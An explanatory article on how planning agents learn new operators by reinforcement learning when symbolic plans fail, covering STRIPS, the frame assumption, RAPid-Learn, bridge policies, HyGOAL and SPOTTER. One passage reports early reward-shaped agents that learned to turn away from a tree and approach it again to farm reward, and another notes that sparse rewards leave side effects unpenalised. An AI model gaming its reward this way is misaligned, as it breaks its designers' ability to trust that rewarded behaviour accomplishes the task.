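# Learning New Planning Operators by Reinforcement Learning When Symbolic Plans Fail

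## What is a planning operator, and in what ways can a plan fail?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. In symbolic planning, an engineer describes each action an agent can take by writing down what must hold before it and what will hold after it. The planner then searches for a chain of these descriptions that ends in the goal. It can assemble a long course of action without any practice, but only from the descriptions it has. Reinforcement learning needs no such descriptions because the agent learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward when things go well, and coming to favour the actions that led to reward. This may take millions of trial runs.

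Since about 2020, several research groups have combined planning with reinforcement learning. Their agents plan until planning fails, then switch to reinforcement learning. Some then turn the learned behaviour into a new description that the planner can use next time.

### Operators and the frame assumption

A *fluent* is a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the door is blocked". Formally, it is a predicate applied to particular objects, such as blocked(door) or holding(agent, key). For planning, a list of every fluent's truth value completely describes the world. A goal usually specifies only one or two fluents, because the final values of the others rarely matter.

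An *operator* is the planner's description of an action. The format dates from STRIPS, a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave each operator a name with parameters, a set of preconditions and a set of effects, which they split into facts to add to the model of the world and facts to delete from it. The following operator, for picking up a key, comes from the planning domain that Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2021), in *SPOTTER*, wrote for an agent in a small grid of rooms:

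- Name: pickup(agent, key)
- Preconditions: handsfree(agent); nexttofacing(agent, key); not holding(agent, key)
- Effects: holding(agent, key); not handsfree(agent); not nexttofacing(agent, key); not obstructed(agent)

The fluent obstructed(agent) is true when something is directly in front of the agent, so it becomes false once the agent is holding the key. The original file uses variables in place of "agent" and "key" and requires only that the second be graspable, so the same operator covers the key, a ball or a box. An operator written with variables is called a *lifted* operator.

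The operator lists four effects and omits nearly all of the grid's fluents, which number well over a hundred and include whether the door is locked and which objects are in the same room as the agent. In an earlier problem solver by Cordell Green, which Nilsson and Fikes discuss, the engineer had to supply an axiom for every fluent that an action left unchanged. One axiom would state that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and the program might then have to prove, after each move, that a particular box had not moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* puts the number of axioms at almost M × N for M actions and N properties, so ten actions and a hundred properties would need close to a thousand.

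Nilsson and Fikes replaced the axioms with the *frame assumption*, a convention that an operator's description lists only what the operator changes and everything else is assumed to stay the same. This saves a great deal of labour and is usually but not always right. In the encyclopedia's example, moving an object does not change its colour, unless it is moved into a pot of paint.

SPOTTER makes the assumption explicit, operator by operator. An operator o has three parts there: its preconditions pre(o), its effects eff(o), and a set static(o) of *static fluents*, which the operator's author declares that it does not change. Applying o in a state σ gives the new state

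δ(σ, o) = eff(o) ∪ restrict(σ, static(o))

Applying an operator sets the fluents in its effects and keeps the old values of its static fluents. A fluent in neither set becomes unknown. The hand-written operators in the SPOTTER domain treat nearly everything as static. The exception is putdown, which puts an object down and leaves it unknown whether any door is blocked.

A *plan* is a sequence of operators in which each operator's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier ones produce, and the goal holds at the end. SPOTTER's planner searches for a plan breadth-first from the current state. It tries every applicable operator, then every applicable operator in each resulting state, continuing until it reaches the goal or runs out of new states.

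### A ball in front of a door

The SPOTTER test environment has two rooms with a locked door between them. The agent and the key start at random places in the left-hand room, and the goal is open(door). In the easy version, the plan has four steps: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, and use the key. Each of the first three steps makes a later one possible. For example, picking up the key makes obstructed(agent) false, which must be the case before the agent can go to the door.

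In the harder version, a ball lies directly in front of the door. A person would pick up the ball, drop it somewhere else and carry on as before. The agent can make all of these movements, but the planner finds no plan.

The reason is that going to the door requires the fluent blocked(door) to be false, and no operator in the domain lists "not blocked(door)" among its effects. Lifting the ball clears the doorway in the grid, but pickup has no entry for blocked, so under the frame assumption the planner still treats the door as blocked. Putting the ball down changes blocked(door) from true to unknown, and an unknown fluent does not satisfy a precondition. Leaving it unknown is sensible because the domain describes positions only in relation to objects, without grid cells, so its descriptions are the same whether the ball is dropped in a corner or back in the doorway.

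So the agent lacks an operator for "move the ball out of the way", and the frame assumption is part of why its existing operators are not enough.

### How the fluents connect to the grid

Below the level of fluents, these systems treat the environment as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines it in discrete time steps. At each step the agent perceives a state s and chooses a primitive action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In the grid, a state is the exact layout, including the agent's cell and heading, and the primitive actions include "move forward" and "turn left". A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

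The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards so that quicker solutions score higher. The SPOTTER experiments use γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 if it is ten steps away and about 0.37 if it is a hundred steps away.

Two functions connect the planner to this environment. The *detector* takes a raw state and returns the fluents that are true in it. It discards much of the state, so layouts with the agent in quite different cells can yield the same fluents. The other function assigns each operator an *executor*, the program or learned policy that moves the agent. Nilsson and Fikes asked readers to distinguish operators from executors as early as 1970. The planner applies operators to a model of the world, while the robot runs the corresponding routines.

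Executors have the form of what Sutton and colleagues call *options*. An option consists of an initiation set (the states in which it may start), a policy, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops on recognising that the door is open.

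Sarathy and colleagues turn the frame assumption, which began as a bookkeeping convention for the planner, into a requirement on how executors behave. They assume that the executor of every hand-written operator is *accurate*, meaning that it can start in any state where the preconditions hold, and that it stops only in a state where the effects hold and every static fluent has the value it had at the start. An executor that fetched the key but blocked a door on the way and left it blocked would not be accurate.

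This requirement is an idealisation, and the SPOTTER domain seems to violate it. Lifting the ball out of the doorway presumably makes blocked(door) false, but pickup treats that fluent as static. Elsewhere, the paper requires only that the executors be "more or less correct".

When SPOTTER has to learn, it uses *Q-learning*. The agent keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward to expect from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it updates one entry:

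q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket are the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. Together they form a new estimate. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the table starts at zero. The first time an action earns a reward of 1, its entry rises to 0.1. The next time the agent takes the action that leads to the state where it earned the reward, that earlier action's entry rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Value spreads backwards from the reward a little on each visit, so a long task with a single reward at the end takes a long time to learn.

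The agent must also keep exploring. Commonly, it takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If it keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates are suitable, the table converges to the optimal values.

### Three ways for a plan to fail

The blocked door is a case of a *missing operator*. The vocabulary contains every relevant fluent, and some sequence of primitive actions reaches the goal, but no sequence of operators does. The agent discovers this before it moves.

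In other cases the planner returns a plan, but a *step does not have its expected effects*. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Learning to Bridge the Gap*. A robot in a row of cells must turn on a light at the far end. It has skills for moving left and right and for working the switch, and the plan is to move right until it reaches the light and then switch it on. But the planning model leaves out a door in the row, and when the robot reaches the door, the "move right" skill does not move it. The program that follows the plan stores the expected effects of each action and raises a "stuck" flag when they do not hold.

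In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) apply the same test in a crafting world modelled on the game Minecraft, where an agent breaks trees for logs on the way to making a pogo stick. They then change the rules so that, in one variant, the agent can break a tree only while holding an axe. In another, breaking a tree has no effect, and the agent must use a new action to scrape planks from it. The operator for breaking a tree still lists a log among its effects, so the planner keeps including that operator in its plans. The term *impasse* covers both situations described so far, in which the planner finds no plan or a step fails to produce its expected effects.

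The remaining kind of failure has to do with *vocabulary*. In Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Recover, Discover, Plan*, a robot has to take a hammer out of a drawer. The drawer is closed, the grasp fails, and the robot has no predicate IsOpen with which to represent the problem. On the surface this looks just like the axe, since here too a step has failed. The difference is in the repair. An engineer could mend the tree-breaking operator by adding "holding the axe" to its preconditions, because the crafting domain already has a predicate for holding things. Nobody can add "the drawer is open" to the preconditions of a grasp in a language that has no way of expressing it. (The system in that paper, ReSYNC, learns such predicates from its own recoveries.)

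Goel and colleagues report a similar gap. In their hardest variant, the agent can get rubber only by placing a tap at a rubber tree, which involves standing one block away from the tree. The planning domain has no predicate for standing one block away from anything.

These last two kinds can overlap. The light-switch robot is arguably an example of both, since its planner has no representation of doors.

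Planning again works when a plan has gone out of date. If somebody moves the key, a new search from the new state finds a new route. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (Du, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) draws a relevant distinction about plan repair, which patches an invalid plan without starting over. Repair works well if the problem description is sound and only the plan is out of date, but it helps less if the description is missing something. The paper addresses planners that drop too many objects from the problem to save time, but the distinction also applies to the door, the tree and the drawer, because each involves an incomplete problem description.

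If the planner searched again with the ball in front of the door, it would cover the same reachable states and again find no goal among them. With the light switch, the robot's position and the fluents have not changed, so the planner would return the plan that just failed. Forbidding the failed step and searching for a detour might work in a building with two corridors, but a single row of cells has no detour. With the hammer, an open drawer and a closed one yield the same fluents and so the same plan, and the planner cannot plan to open the drawer because it cannot represent "open".

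The agent needs information about the world that its operators do not contain, so faster hardware or a better search would not help. One way to get that information is to go back to primitive actions and experiment.

### Side effects

An agent that experiments with primitive actions can change things unrelated to the obstacle. A *side effect* is a change that a behaviour causes but that is neither part of the goal nor needed to reach it. If the agent moved the ball out of the doorway and dropped it in front of a second door, blocking the second door would be a side effect, but clearing the doorway would not, because the agent cannot open the first door otherwise.

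An operator fails when a change that should have happened is missing, whereas a side effect is an extra change that can occur even when the operator succeeds completely. Li, Mishra and colleagues mention a robot that learns to push a block away from a hammer and may disturb a nearby drawer even when the push succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. If the robot follows the frame assumption and updates only its record of where the cup is, its record of where the spoon is will be false.

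The usual tests for an impasse are poor at catching such changes. Goel and colleagues define an impasse as a case where an operator's known effects do not all hold after execution, so their test detects a missing effect but not an extra one. SPOTTER observes the fluents again after each step and checks the next operator's preconditions. This would catch a side effect that prevented the next step, but miss one that did not disrupt the plan.

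A change can also be a side effect whether or not any operator lists it. If an operator lists an unwanted change, a planner can avoid it, provided that someone has told the planner to. If the operator wrongly treats the fluent as static, the planner cannot predict the change, though the detector will register it afterwards. If the ball scratches the floor as it crosses the room, and the domain has no fluent for scratches, the planner will not predict the scratch and the detector will not register it.

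## What does the agent learn when a plan step fails?

When a plan step fails, the agent learns a *recovery policy*, a behaviour that leads from the impasse to a *plannable state*, from which the planner can find a plan to the goal using the operators it already has. The agent therefore does not have to learn the rest of the task. For example, if it can no longer break trees with its bare hands, it has to learn to use an axe, but it already has operators for turning logs into planks and planks into sticks.

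Most of the systems follow the same loop:

1. The planner finds a plan, and the agent runs the executor of each operator in turn.
2. After each step, the detector extracts the current fluents, and the program compares them with what the plan predicts.
3. If an expected effect is missing, the program stops the plan and sets up a reinforcement learning problem at that point. This means fixing what the learner can observe, which actions it can take and what earns a reward.
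4. The learner practises over many episodes, each of which is one attempt followed by a reset, until it succeeds reliably.
5. The agent runs the learned policy and then hands control back to the planner.

*Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models* (LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer, 2020) describes a forerunner of this loop that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The robot follows a planner with a simple, approximate model until something unexpected happens, then switches to a local policy learned from expert demonstrations. This requires an expert who can already get past the obstacle. The later systems use reinforcement learning, which needs a reward instead of an expert, and they differ mainly in what they reward.

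### RAPid-Learn: finding a way back into the plan

Goel and colleagues designed RAPid-Learn for plans that seem sound until a step fails. In the plank-scraping variant of their crafting world, for example, the agent tries to break a tree, and it starts learning when the detector finds no log.

RAPid-Learn first works out which states the learner should aim for. These include states where the failed operator's effects hold, which here means finding another way to get a log. That is enough in the axe variant, but in this one the agent cannot get logs. RAPid-Learn therefore also accepts states where the effects of later operators in the plan hold, if those operators depend on what the failed one should have produced. The operator for crafting planks needs a log and yields four planks. Scraping a tree also yields four planks, so the agent can reach the effects of the later step without a log.

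The reward has three values:

- +1000 if the agent reaches a target state and the planner finds a plan from there to the goal
- −350 if the agent reaches a target state but the planner finds no such plan
- −1 for every other step

The agent loses 350 points for an irreversible mistake, such as crafting too many sticks, which may leave too little material for a pogo stick. This penalty is slightly larger than the 300 points, before discounting, that the agent loses if it wanders for the maximum 300 steps of an episode and achieves nothing.

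Nothing else affects the reward. A policy that gets the log in 40 steps but ruins something irrelevant to the pogo stick scores higher than one that takes 45 steps and ruins nothing.

Rewarding intermediate progress can also cause problems. Goel and colleagues trained pure reinforcement learning agents for comparison, and they rewarded early versions for steps such as approaching a tree. These agents learned to keep turning away from a tree and approaching it again until the episode ended.

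The agent receives only −1 per step until it reaches a target state, so it may take a long time to find one by acting at random. Goel and colleagues assume that whatever is new in the environment caused the failure, and they steer exploration towards it. In some episodes (30% at first, falling to 5%), the planner moves the agent to a randomly chosen new object, such as the axe, before exploration starts. When the agent explores, it also favours any new actions and the operator that just failed. Favouring the failed operator makes sense because it may work again once another condition is met, such as the agent holding the axe.

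Goel and colleagues tried two ways of favouring an action. *Uniform action biasing* halves the probability of all the other actions and shares out the freed probability among the favoured ones. If the favoured actions had a combined probability of 0.2, they now have 0.6. The alternative adds a bonus to the probability of each favoured action a and subtracts the corresponding amount for each of the others:

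c √(ln t / N(a))

Here t is the number of steps so far in the episode and N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a, so the bonus is largest for actions it has seldom tried. The published constant c is 0.0005, so in a 300-step episode the bonus for an action the agent has tried once is at most about 0.001. A bonus that small can change the agent's choice only when the actions' values are nearly equal. Uniform biasing was faster on average than ordinary ε-greedy exploration in four of the five scenarios, though results varied a lot between runs. It was slower in the plank-scraping scenario. Both methods need a list of which actions are new.

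The learner is a neural network with one hidden layer of 24 units. Its inputs are the agent's inventory and readings from eight sensor beams that detect objects around the agent. Its actions include primitive actions and existing executors such as "approach tree", so it can reuse whole skills. Training stops once the agent has succeeded in at least 96 of the last 100 episodes with an average reward of at least 900.

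RAPid-Learn then attaches the learned executor to the failed operator, without creating a new operator or changing the old one's preconditions and effects. In the axe variant, the description of "break tree" still does not mention an axe. The next time a plan includes that step, the agent tries the original executor, fails, and then runs the learned one. Goel and colleagues left turning executors into symbolic operators for later work, calling it "non-trivial when using function approximators", which include neural networks like theirs.

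After the recovery, the published algorithm moves on to the next operator in the old plan. This works if the agent has found another way to get a log. But if it scraped planks instead, it may reach a step that crafts planks from a log it does not have. The implementation presumably makes a new plan at that point, since the planner has already confirmed that one exists.

Li, Mishra and colleagues call this recovery *reactive* because the agent has to fail before the learned behaviour starts. That does little harm if a failure wastes only a few steps. In one of their experiments, however, a robot arm inserts Lego blocks into a tower, and one block starts trapped in the corner of a box. If the arm does not reposition the block before trying to insert it, the attempt fails and leaves the task in a state from which the recovery policy cannot recover.

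### Bridge policies: letting the learner call the planner

RAPid-Learn fixes in advance where the learner should rejoin the plan, whereas Li, Kumar and colleagues let the learner decide. Their robot, which encounters an unmodelled door on its way to a light switch, learns a *bridge policy*. This policy can choose any of the robot's usual actions or an extra one, *CallPlanner*, which ends the bridge policy and returns control to the planner. The planner makes a new plan from the current state, and the robot follows it until it reaches the goal, runs out of time or gets stuck again. The learner treats the whole *CallPlanner* call as a single action, however many steps it takes.

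The reward is 1 for achieving the goal and 0 otherwise. If the robot calls the planner while standing in front of the door, it walks into the door again and gets no reward. If it first opens the door, which takes two low-level actions, the planner can take it to the light, and the call gets a reward of 1. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Li, Kumar and colleagues use, this sequence is worth 0.8², or 0.64, at the start. If the learner had to walk the rest of the way itself, taking perhaps 12 actions in all, the same reward would be worth 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09. The learner therefore has a strong incentive to open the door and then hand back control. It finds out by trial and error where calling the planner succeeds, so nobody has to list the plannable states.

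The learner also observes only one of the objects that the robot can interact with, the one nearest to the robot when it got stuck. In this case that is the door. The policy cannot depend on the length of the row or the position of the light, so the robot can use it again at the next door. In the tests, the robot alternated between the planner and the bridge policy in rows of 10 to 20 cells with two to four doors.

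Li, Kumar and colleagues trained a version of the agent without CallPlanner to see how much CallPlanner contributes. In Doorknobs, one of their environments, a robot must reach a target room through doors that its planning model leaves out. The version without CallPlanner also earned high rewards in the small 2 × 2 training layouts, because the whole route was short enough to learn. In larger test layouts, it did much worse than the full method. In all three environments, it got past the first obstacle and then became stuck.

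The restricted view is probably part of the reason. An agent that sees only a door can learn to open it, but has no information about how to reach a light ten cells further on. So the restricted view, which lets the policy transfer from one door to the next, seems to work only when a planner handles everything else. Giving the agent the full state did not help either. It learned less efficiently, and in Doorknobs the state was so large that the method timed out.

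Li, Kumar and colleagues say that, unlike their approach, earlier ones such as RAPid-Learn assume that the original plan is correct apart from the error. This slightly overstates RAPid-Learn's limits, since it can skip steps. But RAPid-Learn's target states all come from steps in the original plan, while a bridge policy can hand back control in any state, including one that calls for a quite different plan. The drawback is that the bridge learner gets no reward until the robot completes the whole task. Li, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it much less efficient in complex environments, and they did not test the two methods against each other.

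They also expect trouble in environments with several kinds of obstacle, because a single bridge policy has to handle all of them. The nearest object may also be the wrong one to look at. If the door were locked and the key were across the room, the learner would not see the key.

*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method for robot arms. The plan is a fixed sequence of controllers, such as "pick", "move" and "place", and the learner has an extra action for each controller. Choosing one of these actions runs that controller and all the later ones, and the learner receives a reward of 1 if the task succeeds. It therefore learns both when and where to re-enter the sequence.

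In one of the paper's tasks, the arm puts a box on a shelf, and the box sometimes hits the shelf and twists in the gripper. The learner learned to move the box deeper into the shelf than usual and then choose "place", which pushed the box against the back wall and straightened it. The designers had intended "place" to start outside the shelf, so a list of re-entry points based on normal use would probably have excluded this solution.

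### HyGOAL: goals that the planner finds during learning

RAPid-Learn trains a new policy from scratch for each new failure, even if a similar one has occurred before. *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Goal-Conditioned Continual Learning in Open World Environments* (Lorang, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to learn separately how to pick up an apple and an orange. The paper's system, HyGOAL, uses a *goal-conditioned* policy π(a | s, g), which takes a goal g as input along with the state s. The goal is a set of fluents, so a single network can learn about many goals and reuse what they have in common.

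HyGOAL trains this network with *hindsight experience replay*, which reuses experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. Suppose a robot arm tries to carry a can to a bin but only manages to unlock a door on the way. The network can still learn from this attempt how to unlock the door.

The experiments use a simulated arm that moves a can from one bin to another with the operators Pick, Reach and Place. The arm's positions and movements are continuous, so a table of states and actions like SPOTTER's would not work. In one scenario, a locked door blocks the way between the bins. The arm must trigger a motion sensor to unlock the door, then push it open.

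HyGOAL's goals are at first just the states in which the failed operator's effects hold, and the planner is used to find more during training. Whenever the fluents change to a combination that the program has not yet checked, the planner searches for a plan from that state to the task's goal. If it finds one, the program executes the plan in the changed environment, with learning switched off. If the plan succeeds, the program adds the state to the set of goals. Otherwise, it records the state so as not to check it again. Reaching any goal gives the same fixed reward and every other step gives a reward of −1, so the agent learns to reach the goal that takes the fewest steps.

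Lorang, Goel and colleagues call the added goals *shortcuts*. In the locked-door scenario, a state with the door open could be a shortcut if the existing executor for Reach works from there. The arm would then have to learn to open the door but not to carry the can past it. Shortcuts do not help with every obstacle. When a pole stood between the bins, HyGOAL gained nothing from them, and RAPid-Learn did better.

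If the learned policy produces the failed operator's effects, HyGOAL attaches the policy to that operator as an executor, as RAPid-Learn does. It can keep several executors for the same operator and try them in turn. If the policy instead ends at a shortcut where those effects do not hold, HyGOAL writes a new operator, which RAPid-Learn does not do. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) describes a later system that uses the same basic loop and also rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar states.

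### Learning with larger actions

The difficulty of the learning problem also depends on which actions the learner can take. In *Adapting to the "Open World"*, by Lorang, Horvath and colleagues, these actions depend on the failure. The agent drives a simulated car. If parked cars block a lane, only the "follow lane" operator fails, and the agent learns a new way to combine its existing operators, such as changing lanes to the left and right. A flat tyre affects every operator, so the agent has to learn new low-level controls for each of them. The method has to tell these cases apart, and in the experiments it did so simply by counting the failed operators.

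In *Fixing symbolic plans with reinforcement learning in object-based action spaces*, Thierauf and Scheutz leave the robot out of the simulation. The learner moves objects directly, such as by sliding a drawer along its rail or lifting a block. It receives a reward of 1 when a symbolic condition such as on(table, block) becomes true. If the block is in a closed drawer, it learns that the drawer must open before the block can come out. A ready-made mapping then converts these events into robot actions such as "open drawer" and "grab block".

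The policy describes only what happens to the objects, so Thierauf and Scheutz could use the same one on a fixed arm and a mobile robot. They argue, plausibly, that training is faster because the learner does not have to learn to work a gripper, but they report no training times. Their method also requires a robot action for every object movement in the solution, so it can find new sequences of existing skills but cannot learn a skill the robot lacks.

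### When does the planner get control back?

The table compares what each system counts as success for the learner, how it recognises a failure and where practice begins.

| System | The learner succeeds when | Sign of failure | Starting point for practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPid-Learn (Goel and colleagues) | It reaches the effects of the failed step or a dependent later step, and the planner finds a plan from there | An expected effect is missing | The start of the task, followed by the plan up to the failed step |
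| Bridge policies (Li, Kumar and colleagues) | The goal of the task holds | The next operator's preconditions do not hold | The state in which the robot got stuck |
| RecoveryChaining (Vats and colleagues) | The goal of the task holds | Hand-designed tests, such as a limit on force | Recorded failure states in a simulator |
| HyGOAL (Lorang, Goel and colleagues) | It reaches the failed operator's effects or a tested shortcut | An operator cannot run or lacks its expected effects | States with the same fluents as the failure |
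| ReSYNC (Li, Mishra and colleagues) | Replanning from the final state and executing the plan achieves the goal | Collisions and similar events in a simulator | Recorded failure states and variations on them |
| Object-based learning (Thierauf and Scheutz) | A symbolic condition on the objects holds | The planner cannot complete a plan | A simulated copy of the scene |

RAPid-Learn checks only that a plan exists according to the planner's operators. But the change that broke one operator may have broken others, so the agent may recover and soon get stuck again, as it does in the rubber-tree variant. Executing the plan exposes such problems, but is much slower because every check means carrying out the rest of the task.

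Two of the systems run this check less often by using a classifier to predict whether a state would pass it. ReSYNC executes plans early in training, trains the classifier on the results and then relies on its predictions. Vats and colleagues are more cautious in the faster version of their method. They use a classifier only if at least 95% of its positive predictions are correct, and they still run the real check 20% of the time when a prediction is confident.

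Both kinds of check concern only the goal, so the learner isn't penalized for a side effect unless it obstructs the rest of the task. Vats and colleagues partly address this in a version of the shelf task that has other objects on the shelf and counts toppling one or turning it too far as a failure.

The tests for failure also have gaps. Li, Kumar and colleagues' program sets its "stuck" flag by checking the preconditions of the next operator, although they describe the flag as a test for missing effects. If a missing effect matters only three steps later, the robot carries on until then, and the learner starts in the wrong place. RecoveryChaining needs a detector that stops the robot before the damage becomes irreparable, and ReSYNC needs the object that caused the failure to be identified.

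All these methods also depend on practising the same failure repeatedly. This is easy in a grid world, but with a real robot, someone would have to put the hammer back and close the drawer after every attempt. HyGOAL is especially demanding because it executes plans in the middle of an episode and then returns to where it was before, which presumably requires a simulator that can save and restore its state.

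Robots are usually trained in simulation. Vats and colleagues trained their policy this way and transferred it to a real arm, where it recovered in 14 of 15 trials. However, they had chosen and simulated the type of failure in advance, a collision caused by a wrong estimate of position. Lorang, Horvath and colleagues point out that a robot in an open environment cannot count on this. A change that its simulator already included would not be new, and practising in a simulator without the change is of limited use. They suggest, but have not yet built, a system in which the robot works out roughly what has changed, adds that to the simulator, learns part of the policy there and finishes training with a few attempts in the real world.

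## How is a learned behaviour turned into a new planning operator?

RAPid-Learn attaches a learned policy to the operator that failed. When a ball lies in front of the door, the planner finds no plan, so the agent has not yet moved and no operator has failed. The agent can learn to shift the ball, but the planner cannot include this behaviour in a plan without a description of its preconditions and effects.

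SPOTTER produces that description without human help. It uses the planner to derive the effects, by working out what the remaining steps need. It then uses the learner to derive the preconditions, by finding situations in which the learned behaviour has a high value.

### The operator discovery problem

Sarathy and colleagues call an executor a *solution* to a task if it can start in any of the task's start states and stops, after a finite time, exactly when the goal holds. A solution can consist entirely of primitive actions, whereas a *planning solution* supplies a working sequence of operators for every start state. The blocked-door task has a solution but no planning solution.

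In the *operator discovery problem*, the program starts with a set of operators O that is not enough for the task. It must construct a set of new operators O′, with an executor for each, so that a planning solution exists with O ∪ O′. The fluents and the detector stay the same.

Taken literally, the problem could always be solved with one operator. Its preconditions would describe the start, its only effect would be open(door), and its executor would do everything from moving the ball to turning the key. This would be ordinary reinforcement learning labelled as an operator, and it would help with few other goals. Sarathy and colleagues want a planning solution because a planner can adapt to new goals, so SPOTTER searches for operators that leave at least the last step of the task to the planner.

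An earlier, related problem is the *MacGyver problem*, which *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) named after a television agent who escapes from danger using household objects. In a MacGyver problem, the agent's sensors and actuators would allow it to reach the goal, but it can't get there using only the part of the world it knows about. For example, an agent that has to tighten a screw without a screwdriver must discover that a coin will do. In another example, the agent must move a block without touching it. It can cover the block with a towel and push both, but it starts without a predicate for "covered" or an action for pushing. SPOTTER deals with a narrower case, in which the vocabulary is adequate and only operators are missing.

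Sarathy and Scheutz also proved that recognising a MacGyver problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. An agent at an impasse therefore cannot, in general, work out in advance whether there is anything to discover. SPOTTER explores without trying to determine this first, and continues until it reaches a plannable state. The published pseudocode has no step that ends the exploration if no such state exists.

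### Exploring until a plan appears

An episode with the blocked door goes as follows:

1. The planner searches forward from the current state and finds no plan. The program stores all the fluent states that the search visited, since the agent can reach these by planning.
2. The agent starts taking primitive actions, at first more or less at random.
3. After each action, the detector extracts the fluents and the planner searches again from the new state.
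4. When a search succeeds, exploration stops. The program works backwards through the plan to obtain a series of subgoals and creates a Q-learner for each new one.
5. The program looks for preconditions for every learner it has. Where it finds some, it adds a new operator and executor to the planning domain.
6. The planner takes over and brings the agent to the goal.

Searching for a plan after every action takes a lot of computation. The program stores plannable states so that it can identify them later without a search, but in the pseudocode it does not store the states where a search failed.

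The program repeats such episodes until the agent completes one without an impasse. This test is weaker than the definition requires, because a planning solution has to cover every start state, while a single episode tests only one pair of starting positions for the agent and the key.

When the ball is in front of the door, the planner finds a plan only after the agent has dropped the ball somewhere else and the detector has registered that the door is clear. Lifting the ball isn't enough, because the agent cannot pick up the key while it is carrying something, and the planner can free the agent's hands only with the operator putdown, which makes blocked(door) unknown.

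### Working out the effects

The usual four-step plan works again from that state. The program must now choose a goal for the learner. It could use the complete fluent state in which exploration stopped, but that state assigns values to nearly 150 fluents, most of which are irrelevant to opening the door.

SPOTTER instead uses *regression*, a standard technique for planning backwards from a goal. The textbook section *Regression Planning* describes the result of regressing a subgoal through an action as what must be true immediately before the action so that the subgoal is true immediately after it. For a set of fluents σ and an operator o, Sarathy and colleagues write this as

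δ⁻¹(σ, o) = pre(o) ∪ (σ \ eff(o))

The program takes the fluents that must hold after the step, removes those the step achieves, and adds the step's preconditions. This works only if the step does not undo part of the subgoal. In the textbook's example, a robot cannot achieve "holding coffee in the office" by picking up coffee, because it can do that only in the coffee shop. SPOTTER avoids this problem because it regresses only through plans that its forward search has already found to reach the goal.

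The table works through the plan from the last step to the first, starting from the goal open(door). It omits the argument "agent" and shortens "nexttofacing" to "facing".

| Step | Required fluents that the step achieves | Preconditions of the step | Required before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the key | open(door) | facing(door), holding(key), locked(door) | facing(door), holding(key), locked(door) |
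| Go to the door | facing(door) | not obstructed, not blocked(door), inroom(door) | holding(key), locked(door), not obstructed, not blocked(door), inroom(door) |
| Pick up the key | holding(key), not obstructed | handsfree, facing(key), not holding(key) | handsfree, facing(key), not holding(key), locked(door), not blocked(door), inroom(door) |
| Go to the key | facing(key) | not holding(key), facing(ball), inroom(key) | facing(ball), handsfree, inroom(key), inroom(door), locked(door), not holding(key), not blocked(door) |

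The seven fluents at the bottom right are exactly the subgoal that Sarathy and colleagues give for this puzzle. If all seven hold, the planner can reach the goal from there, whatever the values of the other fluents.

One of the seven, facing(ball), is there only because of the operator the planner chose, since the agent does not need to face the ball to fetch a key. The domain has one operator for going to an object when nothing is directly in front of the agent and another for when something is. The agent had just dropped the ball and was still facing it, so the planner chose the second, and facing(ball) became part of the subgoal. If the agent had been facing an empty cell, the subgoal would have contained "not obstructed" instead. Regression thus finds the most general starting point for one particular plan, and that plan depends on where exploration stopped.

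### Training the learners

Each set in the right-hand column becomes both the subgoal of its own Q-learner and the effects of a candidate operator. A learner receives a reward of 1 when its subgoal holds and 0 otherwise.

A separate learner controls the agent during exploration and receives a reward of 1 for reaching any plannable state. The subgoal learners update their tables from the same experience. Q-learning allows this because each update uses the best next action in the table, even if the agent takes a different one.

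In this puzzle, probably only one of the four learners receives any reward. Exploration stops as soon as the planner finds a plan, which happens just after the agent drops the ball. The agent is then facing the ball with empty hands, as the last row requires. The other rows require it to be holding the key, or facing the key or the door, so their learners receive no reward.

When a learner is good enough, its table becomes an executor, which takes the highest-valued action in each state and stops when the subgoal holds. The new operator has no static fluents, so after applying it the planner treats the seven effects as known and every other fluent as unknown. Sarathy and colleagues leave operators with static fluents to future work. Their executors use only the current state, but an executor for an operator with static fluents would have to store its starting state to make sure those fluents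 had the same values at the end.

This is also why the effects include fluents that the behaviour doesn't change. The door is locked both before and after the agent moves the ball, but the plan needs locked(door) later, and the planner could not assume it still holds if the operator did not list it.

### Finding the preconditions

The planner must be able to reach a state where the new operator's preconditions hold, and the learned behaviour must succeed from there. SPOTTER searches for these preconditions with an algorithm called GEN-PRECON.

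GEN-PRECON begins with the fluent states that the planner can reach using its existing operators, and keeps those from which the learner's values are high enough. Any of these states could serve as the new operator's precondition, but it would be too specific because it fixes every fluent. GEN-PRECON therefore compares each one with every fluent state that the learner has visited and takes the *intersection*, the fluents on which the two states agree. Suppose the planner can reach a state where the agent is holding the key and the door is blocked, and the learner has visited a state that is identical except that the door is clear. The intersection contains every fluent except blocked(door), so it covers both states.

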